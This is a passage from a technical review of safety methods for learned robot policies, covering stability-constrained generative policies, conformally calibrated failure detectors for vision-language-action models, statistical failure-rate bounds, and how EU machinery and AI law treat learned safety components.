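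| Policy | Handwriting: missed | Several routes: missed | Pouring: missed | Commands per second, 2D | Commands per second, full hand pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stability condition | 40.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 342 | 148 |
| Soft | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 342 | 148 |
| Hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17 | 13 |

One version of the hard variant, with a different type of invertible network, missed the goal in 0.044% of handwriting runs. The paper's text also mentions a few failures of the hard variant in the pouring task, in fewer than 0.03% of runs.

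Only the hard variant comes with the proof, but it was 12 to 20 times slower than the unconstrained policy, and its pouring motions were on average 61% farther from the demonstrations. The soft variant was as fast as the unconstrained policy and slightly closer to the pouring demonstrations. An engineer who doesn't need a proof would probably choose the soft variant.

Both variants could still represent several routes. The older stable methods in the comparison missed parts of the demonstrated routes, and their average distance from the demonstrations to the nearest generated motion was more than nine times as large.

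Because the hard variant guarantees convergence by construction, it needs no set computations and can handle far more state variables than a reachability tool. In a simulated chemical reaction with 1,682 state variables, it reached the steady state from all 1,024 random starts, while the soft variant missed it from 2.3% of them. Some of the hard variant's runs left the permitted range on the way. SFMDS can also enforce a safety property by forbidding velocities that point out of a chosen region, but the hard variant did not include this condition.

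Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also tested the hard variant on a humanoid robot that learned from 15 demonstrations to insert a cylinder into a container. The robot reached the target from most starting positions and recovered when people disturbed it. A few runs failed because the arm reached the limits of its workspace or was about to hit the robot's own body, neither of which the theorem covers. To run fast enough, the controller approximated some derivatives of ψ, so the proof does not strictly apply to it.

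### Progress of the objects

*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines V on the objects, because a hand can reach the right position and still leave an object in the wrong place. On Push-T, for example, V is a weighted error in the block's position and angle. The method keeps a pretrained policy unchanged and searches for better samples from it.

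The policy outputs its motion in chunks, each a short series of waypoints for a conventional controller to follow. If V_k is the task error before chunk k, the chunk has to stay within a "funnel" with two limits:

- V never exceeds (1 + d)V_k during the chunk.
- V is at most (1 − γ)V_k at the end of the chunk.

The first limit allows temporary setbacks, because a robot often has to move a block the wrong way before it can push it into place. If every chunk satisfies its funnel, the theorem gives

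V ≤ (1 + d)(1 − γ)^k V_0

throughout chunk k. With d = 1 and γ = 0.05, for example, it takes 104 chunks to guarantee that the error stays below 1% of its initial value.

The search works as follows:

1. Sample a chunk from the policy and simulate its effect on the objects.
2. Vary the random noise from which the policy generates the chunk, and simulate the results.
3. Use the best candidates to choose the next variations, and repeat until the search stops improving or runs out of time.
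4. Execute the best chunk, observe the scene again and start over.

A simulation gives V only at separate moments, so the funnel also needs a check between them. Let g be V minus the permitted value, and suppose g changes at a rate of at most L. Between two samples g₁ and g₂ taken Δ seconds apart, g cannot exceed (g₁ + g₂ + LΔ)/2. For samples of −0.02 and −0.03 taken 0.02 seconds apart, this bound is −0.015 if L is 1 per second, so the chunk passes. If L is 3, the bound is +0.005 and the chunk fails. Paiola and colleagues estimate L from the same samples, so the check is approximate and not a proof.

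In 400 simulated runs per method, the search raised success from 31.3% to 88.5% on Push-T and from 77.0% to 86.0% on stacking three cubes. Most of the gain came from requiring progress by the end of each chunk, which alone gave 86.8% on Push-T and 86.0% on stacking. Funnels that also limited setbacks mainly helped the robot keep its progress. When Paiola and colleagues required progress throughout each chunk, as an ordinary Lyapunov condition does, success on Push-T was only 54.5–60.5%.

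The theorem covers few of these successful runs because the search executes its best chunk even if that chunk violates the funnel. With the funnel that achieved 88.5% success, only 60.5% of the executed chunks passed the approximate check. If chunks passed independently, fewer than 1% of runs with ten chunks would satisfy the funnel throughout. The success rate is therefore good evidence that the search works, but not that the theorem's conditions usually hold. Paiola and colleagues also do not prove that a suitable chunk exists at every step.

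The search also increases the time per chunk from 0.01 seconds for the policy alone to 0.8–1.4 seconds on Push-T, 2.0–5.0 seconds on stacking and up to 8.3 seconds on an assembly task. The scene must not change during that time, but a person can walk almost 3 metres in two seconds.

Success also trades off against similarity to the demonstrations. In a separate comparison on Push-T, the search succeeded in 86.5% of runs when it kept the noise within the range typical of training, and 11.3% of its motion segments were unlike the demonstrations, about the same share as for held-out demonstrations. Without this restriction, success rose to 96.0%, but the share of segments unlike the demonstrations rose to 34.1%.

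### From the theorem to a working robot

The SFMDS theorem assumes that the hand moves at exactly the velocity the policy commands, but a real robot has inertia. If the approaching robot reaches its target gap of 1 metre at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, it travels another 8 centimetres before stopping, and V rises as it does. A valid V for this robot would have to include its speed. Alternatively, a reachability tool could bound the tracking error, as in the method of Nath and colleagues, and the robot would then converge to within that error of the target.

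Paiola and colleagues include the tracking controller in their simulation but assume that the real motion matches the simulated one. This was true in their tests because the same simulator predicted and executed the motion. If model error raises V by at most ε in each chunk, the bound on V converges to ε/γ instead of zero, which is 20ε for γ = 0.05.

Both theorems also assume that the state is known. If the approaching robot overestimates the gap by 10 centimetres, it converges to 0.9 metres instead of 1. The SFMDS policies receive no images, and Paiola and colleagues compute their V from the simulator's exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

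Global stability permits only one resting point. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore had to change the final sections of their pouring demonstrations so that they all finished in the same pose. They name sets of goal states as future work, since a cup can often stand anywhere on a table. The V of Paiola and colleagues allows a set of successful arrangements and can combine several subtasks, but someone has to design it by hand for each task.

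Neither theorem limits contact forces. Many arms use an impedance controller, which acts like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. If a person's hand blocks the arm while the commanded position moves 10 centimetres further, a spring of 500 newtons per metre presses on the hand with 50 newtons, even though V still falls along the commanded path. Paiola and colleagues' simulation includes contact, but their funnel measures only the objects' progress, so a chunk can pass even if it squeezes someone's fingers.

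For a vision-language-action model, the instruction determines the target, and every new target needs its own V. If the model misreads the instruction, a stable controller takes the robot to the wrong target. Changing the instruction frequently can prevent convergence, even if the controller is stable for each target separately. In the approach example, the distance to the target shrinks by 5% per step, so the robot takes 5.9 seconds to get from 1 metre away to within 5 centimetres. If the target gap switches between 1 and 2 metres every five seconds, the robot never gets within 5 centimetres of either target.

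## Calibrated failure alarms and success-rate bounds for generative policies

Engineers who want to use a VLA or a diffusion policy unchanged can monitor it instead of formally verifying it. They add a failure detector, usually a much smaller network, that computes a failure score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction. They can also use trial runs to bound how often the policy fails, with or without an alarm.

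### Where the failure score comes from

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that reads a VLA's hidden states, the lists of numbers in the network's last layer before it outputs an action. Plots of these states for ten simulated tasks showed failing runs from different tasks in the same region, so a detector trained on some tasks may work on others. One version, SAFE-MLP, converts each hidden state to a score between 0 and 1 and sums the scores over the run. The other, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Both versions train on successful and failed runs labeled only by their final outcome, and both add less than a millisecond per step.

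Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed FIPER, which needs no failed runs. It combines two scores:

- The image score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and its error grows on images unlike those.
- The action score measures the spread of the policy's samples. At every planning step the policy generates a batch of action sequences, and FIPER estimates their entropy.

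Variance would be a poor measure of this spread. Suppose the robot can pass an object on either side, so one coordinate of the action is +1 in half of the samples and −1 in the other half. The variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. A policy with no clear plan, whose samples are spread evenly over twenty bins between −1 and 1, has a lower variance of 0.33 but a higher entropy of 3.0. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds.

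### A threshold that changes during the run

Even a successful run can have a higher score while the gripper closes than at the start, so both detectors can use a threshold that varies with time. The method is called functional conformal prediction:

1. Collect successful runs and divide them into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ_t and a typical spread σ_t at every step t.
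3. Give each run in the second group a single number, the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t at any step.
4. Take the conformal threshold h of these numbers, and raise an alarm when s_t > μ_t + hσ_t.

This is the weighted maximum described earlier for forecast errors, applied to failure scores. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then

P(an alarm at any step, given that the run succeeds) ≤ α

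The guarantee applies only to successful runs. A detector that never fires has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it meets the guarantee for every α even though it detects no failures. Calibration can produce such a detector. With ten runs in the second group and α = 0.05, no finite threshold exists, so the alarm never sounds. An alarm that sounds at random in 5% of runs also meets the guarantee for α = 0.05, but it detects only 5% of failures.

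α also does not determine how likely a failure is after an alarm. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1−α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and a detector with α = 0.05 catches 80% of the failures. In 1,000 runs there will be about 8 correct alarms and up to 50 false ones, so perhaps only one alarm in seven precedes a failure.

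"Success" in these experiments means that the robot completed its task, but *SafeVLA-Bench* found that a successful run can still break safety limits, for example through hard contact. If the calibration set includes such runs, the threshold is set as if hard contact were normal, and an alarm about it counts as a false alarm. Engineers who want a safety alarm have to label the calibration runs by whether they were safe.

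### How well SAFE and FIPER detect failures

*SAFE* tests its failure detector on three VLAs in simulation and on one of them with a real Franka arm. The real-arm data contain 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, three of which were kept out of training. *SAFE* reports the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 81% on tasks it had trained on and 78% on unseen tasks, where the best alternative reached 74%. It also did best on the real arm. In the two failed real runs that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

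Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Some test runs had altered conditions, such as different block sizes. The table shows results for three kinds of threshold, averaged over all tasks and over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

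| Threshold | Guarantee applies | False alarms | Failures caught | Alarm time, as share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying conformal band | yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| One constant for the whole run | yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 35% | 91% | 30% |

FIPER's main reported results, 78% accuracy and an alarm after 30% of the maximum run length, come from the separate quantiles. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The separate quantiles have no guarantee for the whole run because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. The conformal band has the same accuracy, with fewer false alarms but three times as many missed failures.

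Even the two thresholds with a guarantee gave more false alarms than the guarantee allows. The altered conditions are one likely reason, since the guarantee covers only runs like those in calibration. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the image score on the same runs, which violates the proof's assumptions. For the real tasks, ten calibration runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, so most of the claimed rates could not be guaranteed.

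The alarm times don't show how much warning the robot had, because they are measured from the start of the run and not from the moment something went wrong.

### Calibrating on failures

Engineers need data from failed runs to bound the rate of missed alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tune a warning system so that at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations occur without an alert, using as few as about 1/ε examples. They applied the method to a driver warning system and to robotic grasping, and observed few false alarms.

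The ranking argument works as before, with failed runs in place of successful ones. The engineers record the peak failure score from each of n failed runs and set the threshold at the k-th smallest peak, where k is ε(n+1) rounded down. The peak of a new failed run is then below the threshold with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, 19 failed runs are enough, and the threshold is the lowest of their peaks.

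The guarantee can include a warning time. If the engineers compute each peak only from scores recorded at least one second before the failure, an alarm will precede at least 95% of future failures by at least one second.

An alarm that always sounds also meets this guarantee, so a useful detector needs both kinds of calibration. The successful runs give the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms rare, and the failed runs give the highest threshold that keeps misses rare. When the first is below the second, a threshold between them can keep both errors rare. Otherwise, the scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much, and the engineers have to choose which error to bound or build a better detector.

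Failures can be hard to collect because a policy that fails in 1% of its runs needs about 1,900 runs to produce 19. Engineers can provoke or simulate failures, but the guarantee then covers only failures of the kind they produced.

### Learning an unsafe region from human flags

Some dangers are easier to recognise than to define. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show a person recorded or simulated runs, and the person stops each run at the moment it looks unsafe. Their method turns the N flagged states into a region:

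1. For every flagged state, compute the distance to the nearest other flagged state.
2. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up.
3. Raise an alert whenever the robot comes within r of any flagged state.

A future run that the person would stop then triggers an alert with probability at least 1 − ε. Unlike split conformal prediction, this method uses the same examples to build the region and to calibrate it, which helps when failures are few. The method still needs N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

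For the robot approaching a person, suppose somebody stops four runs, at gaps of 0.60, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.71 metres. The nearest-neighbour distances are 4, 4, 1 and 1 centimetres. For ε = 0.2, r is the largest of these, 4 centimetres, so the alert region runs from 0.56 to 0.75 metres. A gap of 0.50 metres is more dangerous but falls outside the region, because the method measures only similarity to the flagged states and does not account for smaller gaps being worse. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which leaves the guarantee intact.

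They tested the method on a simulated drone that flies through a gate using camera images. One author watched 200 flights and stopped 45. With 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, the average miss rate stayed below ε for every ε they tried.

The proof covers only an alert at the flagged state, so it guarantees no more warning time than the person allowed for. If the person stops runs early, the alerts come early too. The data also have to include every common type of failure. In another simulation, where a drone could hit obstacles on either side of a room, the miss rate stayed near the guaranteed 5% if at least a quarter of the data came from each side. When all the data came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other side.

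### Unseen tasks and shifted conditions

A VLA can receive an instruction for a task that was not in the calibration data. Successful runs of the new task are not exchangeable with those of the calibration tasks, so the false-alarm guarantee does not apply. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that exchangeability holds only "approximately" on unseen tasks.

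The Hide-and-Seek detector addresses a flaw in SAFE's training, which treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including steps when the robot was still doing well. Hide-and-Seek instead trains the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in the score and trains the average after that point to be higher than the average before it.

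Park and colleagues report accuracy both with successes and failures weighted equally and with each weighted by its frequency. The table shows the approximate error rates these two figures imply for the VLA π0 on simulated tasks, assuming that 84% of runs succeed in both groups of tasks, as they do overall. The promised false-alarm rate was 20% on average.

| Detector | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures missed, seen tasks | Failures missed, unseen tasks |
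|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 51% | 34% | 27% |
| SAFE-MLP | 6% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% | 7% | 17% | 15% |

SAFE-LSTM met its guarantee on seen tasks but missed it by a wide margin on unseen ones. The other two detectors met theirs on both, but the engineers could not have known this in advance. These estimates are rough because they rest on three random choices of unseen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM's results varied a lot between them.

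Hide-and-Seek was also 91% and 97% accurate on two sets of unseen tasks with a real xArm 6 arm, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP.

Park and colleagues measured warning time relative to the moment a failure began, which a language model had marked in the videos. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm before this moment, by an average of 2% of the run for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. SAFE-MLP raised its alarm after it, by an average of 27% for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. In a 30-second run, 2% is 0.6 seconds of warning and 27% is a delay of about 8 seconds. These averages leave out the failures that a detector missed.

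In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark the start of each failure frame by frame. Their detector first learns from warning signs in the actions, such as frozen motion or successive plans that disagree. It then learns from human labels on the 15% of training runs where it is least certain. They trained on only three simulated tasks and tested on seven others. With π0, the detector's ROC-AUC for whole runs was 82%, compared with 68% for SAFE-MLP. With OpenVLA, both detectors did hardly better than guessing, at 50–56% for FailureSpot and 55% for SAFE-MLP. In SAFE's own tests on the same benchmark, with seven training tasks, SAFE-MLP had reached 73% with OpenVLA. Training on fewer tasks is a likely reason for the drop.

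The surroundings can change as well as the task. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects, altered backgrounds and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. It then tests the resulting detector under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score averaged over α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

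| Detector | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But on the real robot with π0, where about 58% of runs failed, always predicting failure scored higher than either detector. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and the added runs help only if they resemble what the robot later encounters.

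### Bounding the failure rate of a fixed policy

A team can also put an upper bound on a policy's failure rate without a detector. They freeze the policy, count its failures in n independent runs under the conditions in which it will be used, and apply the binomial formula that Lin and Bansal used for learned value functions.

| Failures in 100 runs | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
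| 0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

The bound holds for a policy of any size because it uses only the outcomes of the runs, but it requires the team to fix the number of runs in advance. A team that tests ten versions of a policy on 100 runs each and keeps one with no failures can claim only that its failure rate is at most 5.2%, because each of the ten versions had a chance to pass by luck.

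Some outcomes are a matter of degree, such as the peak force on an obstacle. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average cost in n runs + C√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Suppose the arm can exert at most 500 newtons and the peak force averages 60 newtons over 100 runs. With 95% confidence, the expected peak force is then at most 60 + 61 = 121 newtons. The average can be low even when a few impacts are very hard, so a bound on individual runs is often more useful. After 59 runs, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will stay at or below the largest force measured in those 59.

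Simulated runs are cheap, and a million of them can bound the failure rate very tightly, but only in the simulator. To transfer the bound, the team can repeat some simulated runs on the real robot with the same starting conditions and instructions. Then

P(real run fails) ≤ P(simulated run fails) + P(simulated run succeeds but its real counterpart fails)

Only real runs can bound the last term. If the event it measures never occurs in m pairs, the term is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing a real failure rate below 1% this way therefore takes about 300 real runs, the same number as without a simulator.

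Simulation saves more real runs when failures are common. If a simulator disagrees with reality in 5% of paired runs, estimating a failure rate of about 30% takes roughly a quarter as many real runs as it would without simulation, for the same precision. Simulated runs can also be used to train a failure detector without invalidating its guarantee, which depends only on the calibration runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation and calibrated it on real runs, and it did better than one trained and calibrated on their small set of real runs.

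### Time and a safe action after the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot still has time to act and a safe action to take. The robot that approaches a person at 1 metre per second needs a second to stop if its wheels slip. Hide-and-Seek's average warning of 0.6 seconds would be too short if the failure caused harm as soon as it began. Often the harm comes later, as when a cup starts to slip before it falls. The detector's speed also matters. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek, which takes a millisecond per step, with a vision-language model that judged camera images and took 2.3 seconds.

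Stopping is a reasonable response to an alarm for many arms, but not for one that is pressing somebody's hand against a table or holding a pan over a hotplate. A drone has to keep its motors running and hover. A walking robot in mid-step may have its centre of mass beyond the edge of its foot, in which case freezing its joints makes it topple. In a simple model with the centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, an overhang of 5 centimetres grows to 50 centimetres in about a second. Such a robot needs a controller that takes one or more steps before standing still, and that controller needs its own safety argument.

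For example, suppose a policy would cause harm in 10% of runs, and the detector misses 5% of those runs and gives false alarms in 20% of the others.

| Response to an alarm | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| No alarm installed | 10% |
| Stopping is always safe | 0.5% |
| Stopping causes a harmful fall half the time | 14% |

In the last case, the alarm makes the robot more dangerous. False alarms alone cause falls in 9% of runs, so for a walking robot the bound on false alarms is itself a safety requirement.

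Feldman and colleagues' drone experiments show the difference between detecting danger and escaping it. Under the original controller, which did not know where the obstacles were, the drone collided in 52% of simulated flights. With the warning system alone, which does not have to bring the drone to its goal, the drone collided in none of 50 test flights. When an alert switched control to a backup controller that steered towards earlier safe flights and then continued to the goal, the drone collided in 7 of 50 flights (14%).

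This backup did better than the alternatives. Forbidding the original controller to enter the unsafe region at any time left a collision rate of 32%. The drone took new routes and hit the corners of obstacles, where no states had been flagged. With the backup controller, the drone flies as it did in calibration until the first alert, so the alert remains reliable, but there is no guarantee about what happens afterwards.

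A robot can also respond to a high failure score by choosing a different action. In simulation, Park and colleagues sampled several action sequences from π0 at each step and executed the one with the lowest score, which raised the success rate from 83% to 87%. Selecting actions this way changes the policy, so the alarm threshold would need new calibration runs.

Neither kind of alarm guarantee covers the response to an alarm, so engineers have to test the policy, detector and fallback together as one fixed system. The binomial bound then applies to that whole system. For the drone with its backup controller, 7 collisions in 50 simulated flights give a 95% confidence upper bound of about 25% on the collision rate.

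## What robot safety law and standards demand of a learned component

The methods described so far produce proofs and probability bounds. But to sell a robot in the European Union, a manufacturer has to show that the whole machine meets the legal safety requirements. How it has to show this depends on what the learned component does.

### When a robot needs an outside assessor

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive and covers most robots for factories, warehouses and restaurants. It excludes machines for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so some home robots may have to meet other laws instead.

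For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself and attaches the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A of that annex contains six categories that always require a notified body, and two of them concern machine learning:

- safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour"
- machinery with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has sold separately, "in respect only of those systems"

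How Annex I treats a robot depends on whether its learned component performs a safety function, because the annex has no category for robots. A safety function is one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The table applies this test to the robot approaching a person, assuming that a trained network counts as self-evolving.

| Design | Learned safety function | Who assesses it |
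|---|---|---|
| A learned policy drives, and a laser scanner with conventional logic stops the robot near people | none | the manufacturer |
| A learned policy drives, and a built-in neural network finds people in camera images and triggers the stop | the person detector | a notified body, for the detector only |
| The robot's maker buys the same detector as a separate product | the person detector | a notified body, for the detector as a product |
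| The policy alone keeps the robot half a metre away | the policy | a notified body, for the policy |

Most of the safeguards in the earlier sections would be learned safety functions if a manufacturer relied on them to protect people. Examples include a learned value function that overrides the policy and a failure detector that triggers a stop. A hand-written barrier function that uses lidar distances would not be a learned safety function. The Machinery Regulation makes no exception for formally verified networks.

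The manufacturer can choose whether the notified body examines one specimen of the design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, or checks each machine individually. The notified bodies agreed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) that for embedded systems they assess only the system itself, not the complete machine. This limits their task, but a person detector is only useful if the robot brakes in time, and the manufacturer alone assesses the braking distance.

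The criteria for Part A help explain why machine learning is on the list. A category belongs there if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks. The Commission can also move a category to Part B, where manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product that follows one meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

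### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

Almost all the policies and detectors in this field stop learning before deployment. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether its strictest procedure applies to these components.

The wording gives some support to a narrow reading, under which only systems that keep learning in use are self-evolving. The rules on risk assessment refer to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve after sale. Annex II's list of safety components also has separate entries for software that ensures safety functions and for self-evolving components. Under the narrow reading, a frozen network would fall under the software entry.

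The purpose of the list favours a broad reading, because it is unclear how to assess a network whether or not it keeps learning. A frozen person detector, for example, can fail on an unusual coat or a reflection, and its maker cannot find that failure by reading the weights.

The clearest statement from an official is in CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), the question-and-answer record of a webinar held by the European standards organisation. A participant argued that self-evolving means further learning during operation. The answer, apparently from the Commission's policy officer for machinery, was that predictability matters more than the name, and that a system should count as self-evolving if a safety function is involved and nobody can predict how the system will react. Another participant objected that "predictable"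 would then need its own definition. The reply was that national market surveillance authorities decide such cases and that the EU Court of Justice has the final say.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, also concludes that pretrained networks count even when their parameters no longer change, but for a different reason. It argues that the law concerns a system's capability to behave in ways it learned. Intertek sells such assessments and benefits from a broad reading, but its advice is also the cautious course for a manufacturer, because a company that wrongly assesses its own product may have to withdraw it from sale.

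Under the predictability test, a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network without random sampling is predictable and therefore not self-evolving. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, and a reachability tool can bound its output over a whole set of inputs. The argument would be harder to make for a diffusion policy, which draws a new sample each time. No authority appears to have ruled on either case.

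The Commission's guide to the Regulation was supposed to settle the matter. The subgroup for AI safety functions had 41 members and planned to have three teams write competing drafts (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). Because of a "wide variety of positions", the subgroup's leader wrote a base text for the others to comment on (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026).

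IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page maintained by a maker of machine-safety software, reports that by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters of its guidance, on protection against corruption, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI. Ten weeks before the law takes effect, the guidance therefore did not address frozen networks. Even a finished chapter would not be binding, as the Commission confirmed in the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

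### Requirements that apply with or without a notified body

A manufacturer that keeps learned components out of the safety function avoids assessment by a notified body, but its machine must still meet the safety requirements. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, errors in any control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. A vision-language-action model that drives an arm is part of the control system, so its mistakes are among the errors the manufacturer has to consider.

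Further requirements apply to control systems that are self-evolving and work with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

The limit on movement is close to a safe set in reachability analysis. A proof that an arm stays inside its permitted space would be direct evidence that it meets this limit, but so would a conventional limiter that cuts the power at the boundary. The limit on the task is harder to express mathematically, for the same reason that semantic hazards are.

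Taken literally, a ban on hazardous errors is stricter than any probability bound. But under the annex, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design need only come as close as possible. The manufacturer must first remove hazards by design, then add protection against those that remain, and finally warn users about what is left. The requirements include neither a mathematical proof nor a maximum failure probability.

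### What changed in July 2026

Until 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes most of this overlap. It takes machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states.

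These acts have to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

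Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, leaving no record that would help the driver or a safety representative find the cause.

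The gap is narrower than this suggests. The existing safety requirements for machinery still apply in full, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the date for machinery is no later than for the rest. The forklift's maker may have to record the brake's decisions from January 2027, only if the brake's network counts as self-evolving. The record would serve only to answer a request from a national authority, so this rule would give the driver no right to see it.

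Ståhl and Romani's worry about definitions is harder to dismiss. Under the amended AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. The European Union's explanatory text excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. A company could therefore try to describe an emergency brake as driver assistance. The definition would still cover the brake, because it also includes components whose failure endangers people.

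Under that second branch, a large policy such as a VLA that controls a heavy arm could count as a safety component under the AI Act, because its failure can endanger people even though it has no protective purpose. It could still fall outside the Machinery Regulation's definition, which requires a component to have a safety function and generally not to be necessary for the machine to work. The AI Act's high-risk class also requires that the product need third-party assessment, and most robots with a conventional safety stop do not need it. The delegated acts will have to specify which policies they cover.

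### The standards an assessor works with

Functional safety standards set how reliable a protective stop has to be, which a law that forbids hazardous errors leaves unspecified. These standards cover the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. For each safety function, the designer judges how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way, and these judgments determine a required performance level from a to e. A stop that prevents serious injury, in a place where people are often present but can usually avoid the danger, needs level d, which means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead, and SIL 2 has the same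 hourly limit as level d. For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default, and the 2025 edition specifies performance for individual safety functions.

The hourly limits concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A neural network's mistake is a systematic failure, because the network repeats it every time the same input occurs. The standards address systematic failures in software mainly through the development process, with written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests traced to each requirement. Reviewers cannot inspect 68,000 trained parameters in this way, let alone 3 billion. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

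ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, was the first document from the international standards bodies on AI in functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for the first. For the second, engineers can still identify the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. For the third, no such methods are known. The report also distinguishes uses of AI, and requires the most evidence for a network that makes decisions within a safety function. A network outside the safety function can still affect it, for example by driving so erratically that the protective stop triggers more often. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes options but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them.

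| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | Fourth edition, 2023 |
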